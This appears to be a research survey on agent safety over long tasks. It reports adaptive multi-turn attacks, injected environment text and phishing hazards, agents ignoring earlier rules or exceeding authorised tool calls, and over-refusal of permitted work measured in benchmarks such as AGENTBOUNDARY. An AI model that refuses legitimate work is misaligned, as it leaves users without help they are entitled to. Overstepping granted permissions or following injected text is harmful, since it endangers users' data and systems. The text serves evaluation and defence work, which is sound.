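Task length can create a transfer gap by itself. An agent that does harm at 1% of steps everywhere will have a harmful step in about 10% of ten-step trajectories and 39% of 50-step ones. The gap is 30 points when measured by trajectories but zero when measured by steps, because the agent is equally careful at each step.

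In practice, harm at one step often affects the chance of harm at the next. If the email assistant saves a stranger's address as the accountant's, every later reply to the accountant is a leak. If 1% of steps are harmful, a 50-step trajectory contains half a harmful step on average, however the harm is spread. If harmful steps always come in runs of five, only 10% of trajectories contain any, and those contain five each.

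The per-step rate of harm can also change over a trajectory. If it rises steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the fiftieth, about 39% of 50-step trajectories will contain harm, but an evaluator who watched only the first ten steps would predict 26%.

The formula remains useful as a bound. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines $h_k$ as the probability of harm at the $k$th opportunity, given everything that has happened so far. If $h_k \ge \epsilon$ after every safe history, each opportunity multiplies the chance of still being safe by at most $1-\epsilon$, so the chance of harm within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, even if the opportunities are not independent. If $h_k$ never exceeds some value, the same argument gives an upper bound on the chance of harm, which is the guarantee a developer would want. But this guarantee requires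 a limit on $h_k$ that holds after every history, and a constraint on expected cost limits only an average.

Here $n$ counts opportunities for harm rather than all steps, and an agent that reads ten newsletters may encounter none. Some trajectories can stay safe forever even if every opportunity carries a positive risk. For example, if $h_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, half of all trajectories do. Shen and colleagues prove that harm is certain in the long run when the lower bounds on $h_k$ add up to infinity, as they do for any constant positive risk.

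Evaluators can check whether the violation rate changes as a task goes on by recording the number of steps until the first violation, as Qi and colleagues recommend. If 20 of 200 trajectories have their first violation in the first ten steps, and 18 of the remaining 180 have theirs in the next ten, the risk has stayed at 10% per ten steps.

### Observed risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts

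In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces where a hostile user adapts each request to the agent's last reply. They ran the same attacks with limits of one, four and eight turns (counted by user message, as in MT-AgentRisk), then at full length, which averages 14.7 turns across the benchmark. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that led to an unsafe outcome, then the percentage the formula predicts from the one-turn rate.

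| | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 / 19 | 17 / 34 | 22 / 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 / 40 | 33 / 64 | 41 / 85 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 / 55 | 47 / 80 | 58 / 95 |

Risk rose with length for every model, but much more slowly than it would if steps were independent. For GPT-4o, 5% of attacks succeeded in the first turn, but after the eighth turn only about 1% of the remaining attacks succeeded in each turn. The easiest attacks probably succeeded early and left the harder ones, so this drop doesn't mean that the agent became more careful.

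Asif and colleagues emphasise delayed failures on the basis of 16 unsafe trajectories. None of them failed in the first four turns, and half had failed by turn 11. These trajectories can't be typical of GPT-4o, since half of its eventual failures came within four turns.

Much of the risk in these long conversations comes from the attacker's ability to adapt. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's previous reply, GPT-4o's full-length rate was 11% instead of 22%. Harm can also rise with length because the harmful part of a request arrives late. In Feng, Ding and colleagues' *AgentHazard* (2026), for example, attackers spread a harmful goal over several requests.

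*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests automatically, also shows the unsafe rate growing slowly as the turn limit increases. Across 180 scenarios, the rate rose from 43.3% with a limit of four turns to 49.4% with a limit of ten. If each turn carried the same independent risk, the rate would have reached about 76%. The rise was larger, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in scenarios designed to expose instability over long interactions.

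### More steps or more text?

On a long task, the agent takes more steps, has more text in its context, and acts further from where the user stated the rules. These changes usually happen together, but they need different fixes. For example, shortening the history might help if the amount of text is the problem, but it could remove a rule the agent still needs.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text. The experiment measured task success, not safety, in 10,664 trajectories from nine models. Three of the four task types were exercises such as keeping a set of account balances up to date. In these, Mittal gave the models the same operations either one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt.

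Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with the single prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes this decline.

Shortening the history made results worse, but it also removed the model's own earlier work, which it may have needed. None of the three arrangements added irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed, so the experiment can't show that extra text is harmless.

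In long trajectories, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which is clear evidence against a constant error rate. Models also rarely recovered from a mistake. This is partly due to the tasks themselves, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong too.

The fourth task type required the model to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, but only 13% of the time with 16. The published rates are all consistent with 15 trials each, so individual rates are imprecise, and most of the models are old. An agent can also fail a task without doing any harm.

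An earlier study, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), kept the task fixed and inserted up to 200,000 tokens of padding into AgentHarm tasks. It used the easiest version of each task so that the models' ability without padding wouldn't limit their performance. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives two different endpoints, about 10% in the abstract and "half as high" in the results.

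Neither change in refusal rate is good evidence that the model became more or less cautious. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its extra refusals may have come from confusion. Grok refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score for completing harmful tasks also dropped sharply. DeepSeek-V3.1 was much steadier, losing about 10 points on harmless tasks. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful requests at every length tested. These are older models, and Hadeliya and colleagues note that the companies hosting them may have added safety filters.

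The position of the padding mattered as well as its length. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task description than when the same amount came after it. Padding after the description separated the instructions from the point where the agent had to act on them.

The two experiments are compatible. Mittal's experiment shows that success can collapse over a few dozen dependent operations, and the padding experiment shows that added text alone can hurt performance, mostly at tens of thousands of tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how their performance declines.

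### When the rule is far back in the history

A long history can also make an agent overlook a rule that is still in its context, even when nobody is attacking the agent or trying to trick it. Suppose the user tells the email assistant to clean up the inbox but to ask before deleting anything. The assistant does so, but after a hundred turns about other things, the user asks it to continue the cleanup and it starts deleting without asking. Shen and colleagues call this failure GHOST ("Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns").

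The SCARBench benchmark has 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. Each scenario has four versions, which combine a short or long history with a rule that is either restated when the task resumes or left in the earlier conversation. The task, rule and tools are the same in all four. The long histories contain 56 to 160 turns but only about 6,000 tokens.

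A strict GHOST failure is a matched pair of long-history runs in which the agent completes the task safely when the user restates the rule but unsafely when the user doesn't. The table gives percentages, averaged over five repetitions. The last column, calculated from the others, shows strict failures as a share of the runs that were safe with the rule restated.

| | Rule restated: safe / unsafe completion | Rule only in history: safe / unsafe completion | Strict failures | Share of safe runs lost |
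|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7 / 1.0 | 76.3 / 12.4 | 11.5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.6 / 1.2 | 79.6 / 9.7 | 8.7 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.3 / 0.2 | 73.6 / 8.9 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.7 / 2.9 | 68.9 / 9.7 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 88.2 / 0.6 | 76.7 / 9.5 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.5 / 2.5 | 47.0 / 31.1 | 27.8 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 / 17.5 | 3.5 / 25.0 | 8.5 | 65 |

Llama-3.1-8B rarely completed a task safely even with the rule restated, and only for that reason is its strict failure rate similar to those of much stronger models. When the rule wasn't restated, it failed about two thirds of the runs it could otherwise complete safely.

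GPT-5.5's safe completion fell only when the history was long and the rule was not restated. It completed 76.3% of tasks safely in that case, 12.4 points below the 88.7% it reached with a long history and the rule restated. With a short history and the rule left in it, it completed 90.3% safely. All seven models lost more from an unrepeated rule when the history was long, and the extra loss ranged from 5.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 36.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

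Six thousand tokens is a small amount of text for these models, so the failures don't come from running out of context window. The agents could still follow the rule when they saw it again. STAR-Guard is a defence that stores safety rules outside the conversation, restates the relevant ones when a task resumes and checks each action against them. It reduced Qwen3.5-4B's strict failure rate from 27.8% to 1.9%. Restating the rules without the check reduced it to 3.7%, while a simple prompt reminder reduced it only to 23.3%. None of these methods required retraining the agent.

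This suggests a weakness in step-level training on short tasks. If the rule always appears a few lines above the action, penalising violations teaches the agent to obey rules it has just read, but gives it no practice in recalling a rule from a hundred turns earlier and recognising that it still applies.

Long conversations may weaken compliance with prohibitions more than with other rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models in conversations of up to 25 turns. In several models, compliance with a ban on bullet points declined as the conversation went on, while nearly every response still began with a required status line. Many safety rules are also prohibitions, but breaking a formatting ban carries no risk, and models may treat a ban on deleting files more seriously.

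In very long tasks, the rule may no longer be in the context, because agent software often summarises old history to save space, a process called compaction. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary left out the user's limits, and in 0% when they had either the full history or a summary that kept the limits. *Governance Decay* (2026) also attributes violations in long-running agents to summaries that delete the rules. Safety training can make an agent generally reluctant to delete files, but it can't restore one user's rule once the software has removed it.

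### A safety judge with more to read

Safety judges face a related problem, because the evidence of danger may be scattered through a long history. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that, like DRAFT, reads a compressed version of the whole trajectory alongside the original text. The training labels mark whole trajectories, not individual steps, as safe or unsafe.

The effect of length was tested on LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts with safety risks, at eight lengths from almost no added context to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's score fell only from about 79% to 76%, while an ordinary supervised judge's score fell below 50%. The score of MAGE, the note-keeping judge that the ReDiR study used for comparison, fell from 78% to 55%.

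TRACE's advantage over MAGE therefore grew with length, from about one point to about 21. Hong and colleagues think this is because MAGE has to select what to record before later steps show what matters, while TRACE compresses the history once it is complete. That advantage isn't available to a judge that has to stop an action before it happens, because the trajectory isn't finished, though the judge could compress the history so far again before every action.

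The test's examples are also mostly passages of text, such as medical advice, so it provides little evidence about long sequences of tool calls. Its score, the "safety rate", doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms, so a judge could lose points by becoming either too permissive or too strict.

### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

None of the agents in these experiments is known to have had step-level safety training. They were general-purpose models whose developers may have given them some form of safety training. Among the judges, only MAGE was designed to learn from a per-step reward. The experiments therefore identify conditions that step-level training must handle, but they don't measure how well it handles them.

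No published experiment appears to give agents step-level safety training on short tasks and then measure harm on longer ones. The closest is *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), which tests whether caution carries over to workflows whose rules change partway through.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks where breaking a rule increases the task reward. In one, the agent can finish more work by making more calls to an outside service than the user has authorised. One version trained on the task reward alone, and another lost 1 from its reward if it broke any rule at any point. The penalty is trajectory-level, although software finds violations by checking the recorded actions.

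On the outside-service tasks with restricted permission, the untrained model finished safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 91.7%.

The transfer test used 32 new tasks in which the agent prepares something for release. After the agent has a passing report, the owner changes the validation rule, and a later review changes the terms of the approval. The finished work is still correct, but the agent must get a new report and a new approval before publishing. The agent trained with the penalty did this safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents completed the work itself in every attempt.

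This is good evidence that a safety penalty can affect behaviour in an unfamiliar workflow. But the 36-point difference combines the caution that the penalty taught with any damage that task-only training did. The advantage also varied with the workflow, and was 10.9 points when the tasks also involved a permission that the owner withdrew and later granted again in a different form. When the approval created new obligations, safe completion rose from 27.1% to 62.5%, but the trained agent still failed in more than a third of attempts.

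These tests change the rules and the type of work, but they don't compare short and long versions of the same task. The penalty might also work less well over longer tasks, because it is the same for one violation as for twenty. An agent that has already broken a rule loses nothing more by breaking it again, so it has a reason to continue if each further violation brings extra task reward. Penalizing each harmful step by more than the extra reward would remove that incentive.

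A direct test would train an agent on 10-step tasks, then run it and the same agent without that training on new tasks of 10 and 50 steps. Half of the long tasks would restate the rule partway through. Suppose the trained agent did harm at 1% of steps with the rule restated and 1.5% without. If the steps were independent, about 39% of the long trajectories with the restatement and 53% of those without it would include at least one harmful step. Roughly 200 trajectories in each condition would usually be enough to detect that difference.

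## Whether the agent has learned judgement or general refusal

An agent that refuses every request has a transfer gap of zero but is useless. Few trained agents refuse everything, but many refuse more after safety training. A low harmful-action rate on new tools could therefore mean that the agent recognises danger, or only that it refuses anything unfamiliar.

### Two assistants with the same harm rate

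Suppose a company tests two email assistants on a mail system that neither used in training. Each gets 100 ordinary tasks and 100 risky ones. In each risky task, the user's request is legitimate and the mailbox contains a trap, but the assistant can still complete the task safely.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 88 | 35 |
| Risky tasks: did harm | 5 | 5 |
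| Risky tasks: finished safely | 78 | 10 |
| Risky tasks: stopped or failed | 17 | 85 |

Both assistants do harm in 5% of risky tasks. If their rates were also 5% on the familiar mail system, both transfer gaps are zero. But A avoids harm mostly by finishing tasks safely, while B avoids it mostly by not doing them. Of the risky tasks each assistant carried out, A did harm in 5 of 83 (6%) and B in 5 of 15 (33%). B is the worse judge of danger when it acts, so a company that made B refuse less often to make it more useful could see much more harm.

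Agents fail tasks through lack of skill as well as by refusing, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that an agent refuses too much. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the separate safety check from Qwen2.5-7B, the agent refused fewer benign AgentHarm requests, but its score on those it attempted fell from 0.61 to 0.42. Evaluators therefore need a count of refusals and the agent's completion rate before safety training. Fewer refusals can also come with more harm, as happened with Phi-4, which refused far fewer benign requests after MOSAIC training.

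### Refusals learned in chat

Training a model to refuse harmful requests without tools can also reduce its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then gave them tools and tested them on 296 harmful behaviours that were absent from training. Harmful tool calls fell most in Mistral-Nemo-12B (by 61.5 percentage points), followed by Hermes-3 (54.8) and Llama-3.1-8B (19.6), and all three kept making the benign calls in the test. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it called a tool for only 80.7% of benign requests. Each model was trained only once, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

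Without such training, a model's refusals in chat don't reliably predict what it does with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models and found that, in the worst case, a model went ahead with the tool call for 66% of the requests it refused in chat. Strengthening the internal signal that accompanies refusal in chat reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by removing the call and seldom by making it safe. A stronger tendency to refuse would make assistant B stop more often, but it wouldn't teach B to finish a risky task as A does.

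### Training for safety, helpfulness or both

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measured safety and helpfulness separately on ToolEmu, where most users mean well but leave out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's metformin dose but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order. It scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness.

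Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of trajectories for the same task, a preferred one $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right).$$

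Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training makes the preferred trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one. Each preference covers a whole trajectory, so it doesn't mark the dangerous step.

The pairs came from 3,888 trajectories that 27 model versions produced on the 144 ToolEmu tasks. Two of these models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, also scored every trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut trained on a random half of the tasks and tested on the rest, and repeated this with three random splits. The test scores always came from the scoring model that had not supplied the training preferences, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned what one model scores highly.

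Safety training made all four models much safer. To see how much of this survived later helpfulness training, Plaut compared three versions of each model by their safety score $S$:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}} .$$

If the three scores were 2.3, 1.3 and 2.5, for example, persistence would be (2.3 − 1.3)/(2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. Measured persistence averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to 105% across models. When the order of training was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the later safety training, so the result isn't explained by second-stage training generally having little effect on these models. Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak.

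### One trade-off line

The second finding relates more directly to general refusal. Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and a downward-sloping line fit the points with $R^2 = 0.77$. Training on both goals together produced another point on that line, even though the data contained trajectories that scored well on both. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of them, averaged between 2.2 and 2.6 on each measure.

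Plaut suggests that the combined training had too little data, with 2,093 or 3,580 pairs depending on the scorer, compared with more than 10,000 for either goal alone. The rule for choosing the pairs may matter as much as their number. The table gives typical scores for different behaviours, with their average in the last column.

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
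| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Offers clear options and waits | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plaut kept a combined pair only if the two averages differed by at least 2. The best possible trajectory averages 3, so a rejected trajectory could average at most 1. Going by these typical scores, a complete refusal or a successful unsafe completion would average too high to be rejected. The combined training would therefore have taught the models to prefer good work to failed, dangerous work, but given them hardly any direct evidence that a safe completion is better than a refusal. This makes the models' failure to leave the line weak evidence that safety and helpfulness conflict in principle.

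A point lower on the line doesn't necessarily mean more refusal either. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered the metformin request by asking for the new dose. This scored 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness, because the trajectory ends before anyone answers the question. A test in which the user replied could give the agent credit for finishing the job.

These experiments provide little evidence about new environments. The test tasks were new, but Plaut split the benchmark by task and not by tool, so agents could meet the same tools in training and testing. Persistence also measures how much caution survives further training, not a change of tools. A cautious agent later trained to be more helpful may keep most of its caution, at least when both stages use the same tasks, as they did here. The experiments do not show whether caution would survive later training on an entirely different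 set of tools.

### The same task, permitted or forbidden

An evaluator can separate judgement from general refusal by keeping the task fixed and changing only whether the agent should do it. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,787 families of matched tasks. The four versions in each family vary in how risky the request sounds and whether the action is permitted. In one family, the task in every version is to add a $50,000 invoice from the same vendor to a budget log.

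| | Sounds routine | Sounds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Add a mock invoice in a test environment | "Inject a fabricated invoice" into a log in a sealed test environment |
| Forbidden | Add an "adjusted" invoice before an audit and upload it to the company's real financial system | Add a falsified invoice to the real system in order to mislead auditors |

An agent that reacts to words will refuse the permitted request that sounds risky and carry out the forbidden one that sounds routine, while an agent that considers the action's effect will do the opposite. Human annotators checked the families containing these two versions, and 98% of their judgements confirmed the intended contrast.

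Yang, Mi and colleagues tested 17 systems on 1,000 families. A language model simulated the tools, and separate automatic judges scored the trajectories. The table shows six of the systems. The last column is the sum of the two rates minus 100, so an agent that went ahead equally often in both cases, and succeeded whenever it did, would score 0.

| | Sounds risky, permitted: completed | Sounds routine, forbidden: safe | Sum minus 100 |
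|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% | 39.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% | 34.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% | 56.6 |

No system reliably completed the permitted tasks while staying safe on the forbidden ones. Kimi K3 came closest, but it failed to complete two fifths of the permitted tasks. The "uncensored" Qwen3.8-27B completed 53 percentage points more of the permitted tasks than the ordinary model and was safe on 31 points fewer of the forbidden ones. Much of the ordinary model's caution must therefore be refusal regardless of whether the action is permitted. This doesn't make the uncensored model preferable, since one leaked database can do more harm than many unfinished tasks. The uncensored model's safety rate over all four versions of the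 tasks was only 72.3%, compared with 98.2% for the ordinary model.

The software around a model also affects its results. With the same GPT-5.5 model and the same tools, the agent program OpenClaw completed 36.6% of the permitted tasks that sounded risky, while Codex completed 28.1%. OpenClaw instructs the model to keep using its tools until the task is done. Both programs were safe on about 99% of the covertly harmful tasks.

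Lack of skill can't explain all of these failures. Yang, Mi and colleagues pool the success rates over the four versions, counting a correct refusal of a forbidden task as a success. Claude Opus 4.8's pooled rate was 80.3%. Even if it handled every forbidden task correctly, it must have completed about 81% of the plainly worded permitted tasks to reach that rate. The alarming wording therefore lowered its success rate on permitted tasks by at least 40 points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a drop of at least 6 points, so a larger part of its failures could have other causes.

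The rates probably overstate how often these systems refuse in everyday use. One permitted request tells the agent to "penetrate" the bulletin system of a senior class to celebrate a student's achievements. Few users would write this, and refusing it is easier to excuse than refusing an ordinary request. In the invoice family, the decisive fact is also in the request itself, so the agent doesn't have to discover it while working. The completion rates are less certain than the safety rates. Annotators who independently scored the same trajectories gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the tool calls but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness.

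An attacker can exploit an agent that reacts to alarming words. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that text injected into an agent's environment can make it abandon legitimate work, and that making agents more risk-averse made the problem worse. One email could stop an assistant's work, as with the MOSAIC agents, but here the email might need only a false warning about fraud rather than a harmful instruction.

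### Correcting the agent's reasoning before it acts

Yang, Mi and colleagues also trained a separate corrector, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to improve these decisions. Before each action, the corrector reads the task, the history and the agent's latest written thought, then either leaves the thought alone or rewrites it. The unchanged agent then chooses its action.

The corrector is trained by supervised learning on single steps. If the original thought is safe and useful, the target is the same thought. If the thought leads towards harm, the target redirects it, and if the agent is refusing permitted work, the target resumes the work. The corrector therefore gets examples of both kinds of mistake, which a safety penalty alone would not provide.

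Across ten agents, the corrector raised completion of the risky-sounding permitted tasks by 18.2 points on average, and every agent improved. Safety on the covertly harmful tasks rose by 5.4 points on average but fell slightly for two agents. The next table compares the trained corrector with an untrained one and with GuardAgent, which writes a program to block unsafe tool calls. Each cell gives completion, then safety, in percent.

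| | Agent alone | Untrained corrector | Trained corrector | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 57.8 / 99.5 | 18.2 / 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 58.9 / 95.9 | 36.4 / 98.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 | 26.0 / 94.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

For GPT-5.5, inserting an untrained corrector produced more than half of the gain in completion, but safety fell by 11.9 points. Training the corrector recovered all of the lost safety and raised completion further. Because both rates rose, this is better evidence of judgement than a lower harm rate alone would be. However, with the trained corrector, GPT-5.5's safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Safety didn't change on the covertly harmful tasks, so it must have fallen by about 5 points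 on average across the other three versions.

The researchers trained and tested the corrector on separate task families, but they built both sets by the same method and around the same categories of risk. The results show that one corrector can help many agents with new tasks of this design. A test on another group's benchmark would be needed to show that the corrector can also tell what is permitted in other environments.

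### A computer-use agent that can stop or carry on

Assistant A's strength was finishing risky tasks safely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, SCOPE, on examples of this. SCOPE is based on Qwen3.5-9B, takes screenshots of a desktop as input, and operates the mouse and keyboard.

Their software generates an ordinary task with an automatic check for success, then makes a risky twin with the same goal and the same check. The twin adds one avoidable hazard: a deceptive pop-up, planted text on the screen, a phishing page, a set of credentials that the agent shouldn't use, or a note with malicious instructions. Kang, Yin and colleagues score a trajectory $\tau$ on the risky twin as

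$$r(\tau) = r_{\text{task}}(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\text{step } t \text{ triggers no hazard}] .$$

The software checks for the hazard after every step, but triggering it once reduces the whole trajectory's score to zero. Checking every step catches an agent that triggers the hazard and then removes the evidence, which a check of the final state could miss. An agent that abandons the task also scores zero.

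Despite this score, SCOPE received no safety reward during training. Kang, Yin and colleagues used the checks to select examples for supervised training. The final set had 2,199 trajectories of ordinary tasks, 460 trajectories in which the agent noticed a hazard and finished safely, and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or had no safe solution. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for completing ordinary tasks.

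The tests of ordinary skill used the 361 tasks of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and the tests of safety used OS-BLIND. Ding, Zhai and colleagues wrote OS-BLIND's 300 tasks by hand for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026). The user's instruction is always harmless, and the danger comes from the environment or from what the task turns out to involve, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73.0% of the tasks. When Claude agents refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered later. This works better for openly harmful requests than for dangers that appear partway through a task.

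The table shows what each kind of training example added for SCOPE, in percent.

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and risk handling | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| All three kinds | 49.7 | 66.3 |
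| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

The 81 refusals account for nearly all of the safety gain. They make up only 3% of the examples, but adding them to the other two kinds raised attack avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%. The model presumably already knew how to refuse, but the task examples never showed it when to stop. Replacing the risk-handling examples with more refusals did not improve safety further, and it lowered OSWorld completion by 6.5 points.

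Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that risk-handling examples preserve usefulness. That is plausible, but leaving those examples out altogether lowered the score by only 1.2 points, well within the 95% margin of about 7 points for a difference measured on 361 tasks, if the runs are independent. The effect of the refusals is far too large to be chance.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised OSWorld completion to 54.17%, while attack avoidance fell only two points to 64.30%. As in Plaut's experiments, most of the safety gain remained after training for usefulness.

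### What was new in the desktop tests

SCOPE's training tasks use OSWorld's format, and OS-BLIND runs on the same desktop system, so neither test requires the agent to act in a new way. However, the OS-BLIND tasks and many of their dangers were new. Pop-ups and phishing, which are both among the training hazards, make up 114 of the 300 tasks. The rest include fraud, harassment, malware and gambling sites, though the 81 refusals may have covered some of these subjects.

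Kang and colleagues give no results by category, but the total implies a minimum for tasks without pop-ups or phishing. After reinforcement learning, SCOPE avoided harm in about 193 tasks. Even if these included all 114 tasks with pop-ups or phishing, it would still have avoided harm in about 79 of the other 186 (42%). The untrained model avoided harm in only 15 tasks in total. Some of the caution SCOPE learned therefore extended to dangers outside the five hazard types.

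The comparison with other agents is less reliable. Ding and colleagues count a task as harmful if any of three runs causes harm, and the figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in SCOPE's results matches theirs. Kang and colleagues don't state how many runs SCOPE had, and fewer than three would have given it an advantage.

OS-BLIND also can't distinguish assistant A from assistant B. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it counts an attack as avoided whether the agent finishes safely, refuses, or gets lost before reaching the danger. OSWorld can't distinguish them either, because its tasks contain no planted hazards. An agent that worked normally until something looked suspicious and then always gave up could do well on both benchmarks. Completion rates on the risky twins would separate the two assistants, but Kang and colleagues report none for twins held back from training.

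SCOPE's OSWorld result does rule out refusal of ordinary tasks on the scale seen with MirrorGuard, a monitor that rewrites an agent's reasoning when it detects a risk. Ding and colleagues found that MirrorGuard cut attack success on OS-BLIND to 16.0% with the agent EvoCUA-8B, less than half of SCOPE's 35.7%, but the protected agent refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks (47%). An agent that refused the same share of all OSWorld tasks could complete at most 53%. SCOPE completed 54%, against 42% before training.

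## Why safe behaviour may transfer less well than task skill

An agent that finishes risky tasks safely has to learn more than one that always gives up, because the safe way to act depends on the details of each task. In May 2026, researchers at Tel Aviv University argued that this makes safety inherently harder to generalize than skill. Their reasoning is that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complex way than how to do it at all, so an agent learns less about safety than about skill from the same sample of tasks.

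Suppose the user asks the email assistant to forward some meeting minutes to a supplier, and later asks it to forward the contracts to the same supplier. A careless assistant makes the same tool call both times except for the file name, while a careful one sends the minutes at once but asks before sending the contracts. Changing about one word in the request therefore changes the careful assistant's behaviour much more than the careless one's.

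### How fast the right behaviour changes

The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply an output can change when the input changes a little. If $Q$ describes a task and $K(Q)$ is the right behaviour for it, the constant is the largest ratio of the two changes over all pairs of tasks:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|} .$$

For the height of a road, it would be the steepest gradient anywhere along the route.

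A learner sees the right behaviour only on the training tasks and has to guess it for other tasks. If a new task lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a training task, copying the behaviour from that training task gives an error of at most $\mathrm{Lip}(K)\cdot\varepsilon$. If the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(K)$ is five times as large, the training tasks have to be one fifth as far apart to give the same guarantee. That takes five times as many tasks if one number describes a task, and $5^3 = 125$ times as many if three numbers do.

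The constant limits only the worst error, so a high value makes good generalization harder to guarantee but doesn't make failure certain. The choice of training tasks also matters. In *Formalizing Task-Space Complexity for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of controllers that perform within a given tolerance across a range of tasks. In simulations of a mass on a spring and a pole balanced on a cart, greedy selection needed fewer controllers than even spacing or random choice.

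### The theorem

The Tel Aviv researchers proved their result for linear control, which is far simpler than tool use. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t .$$

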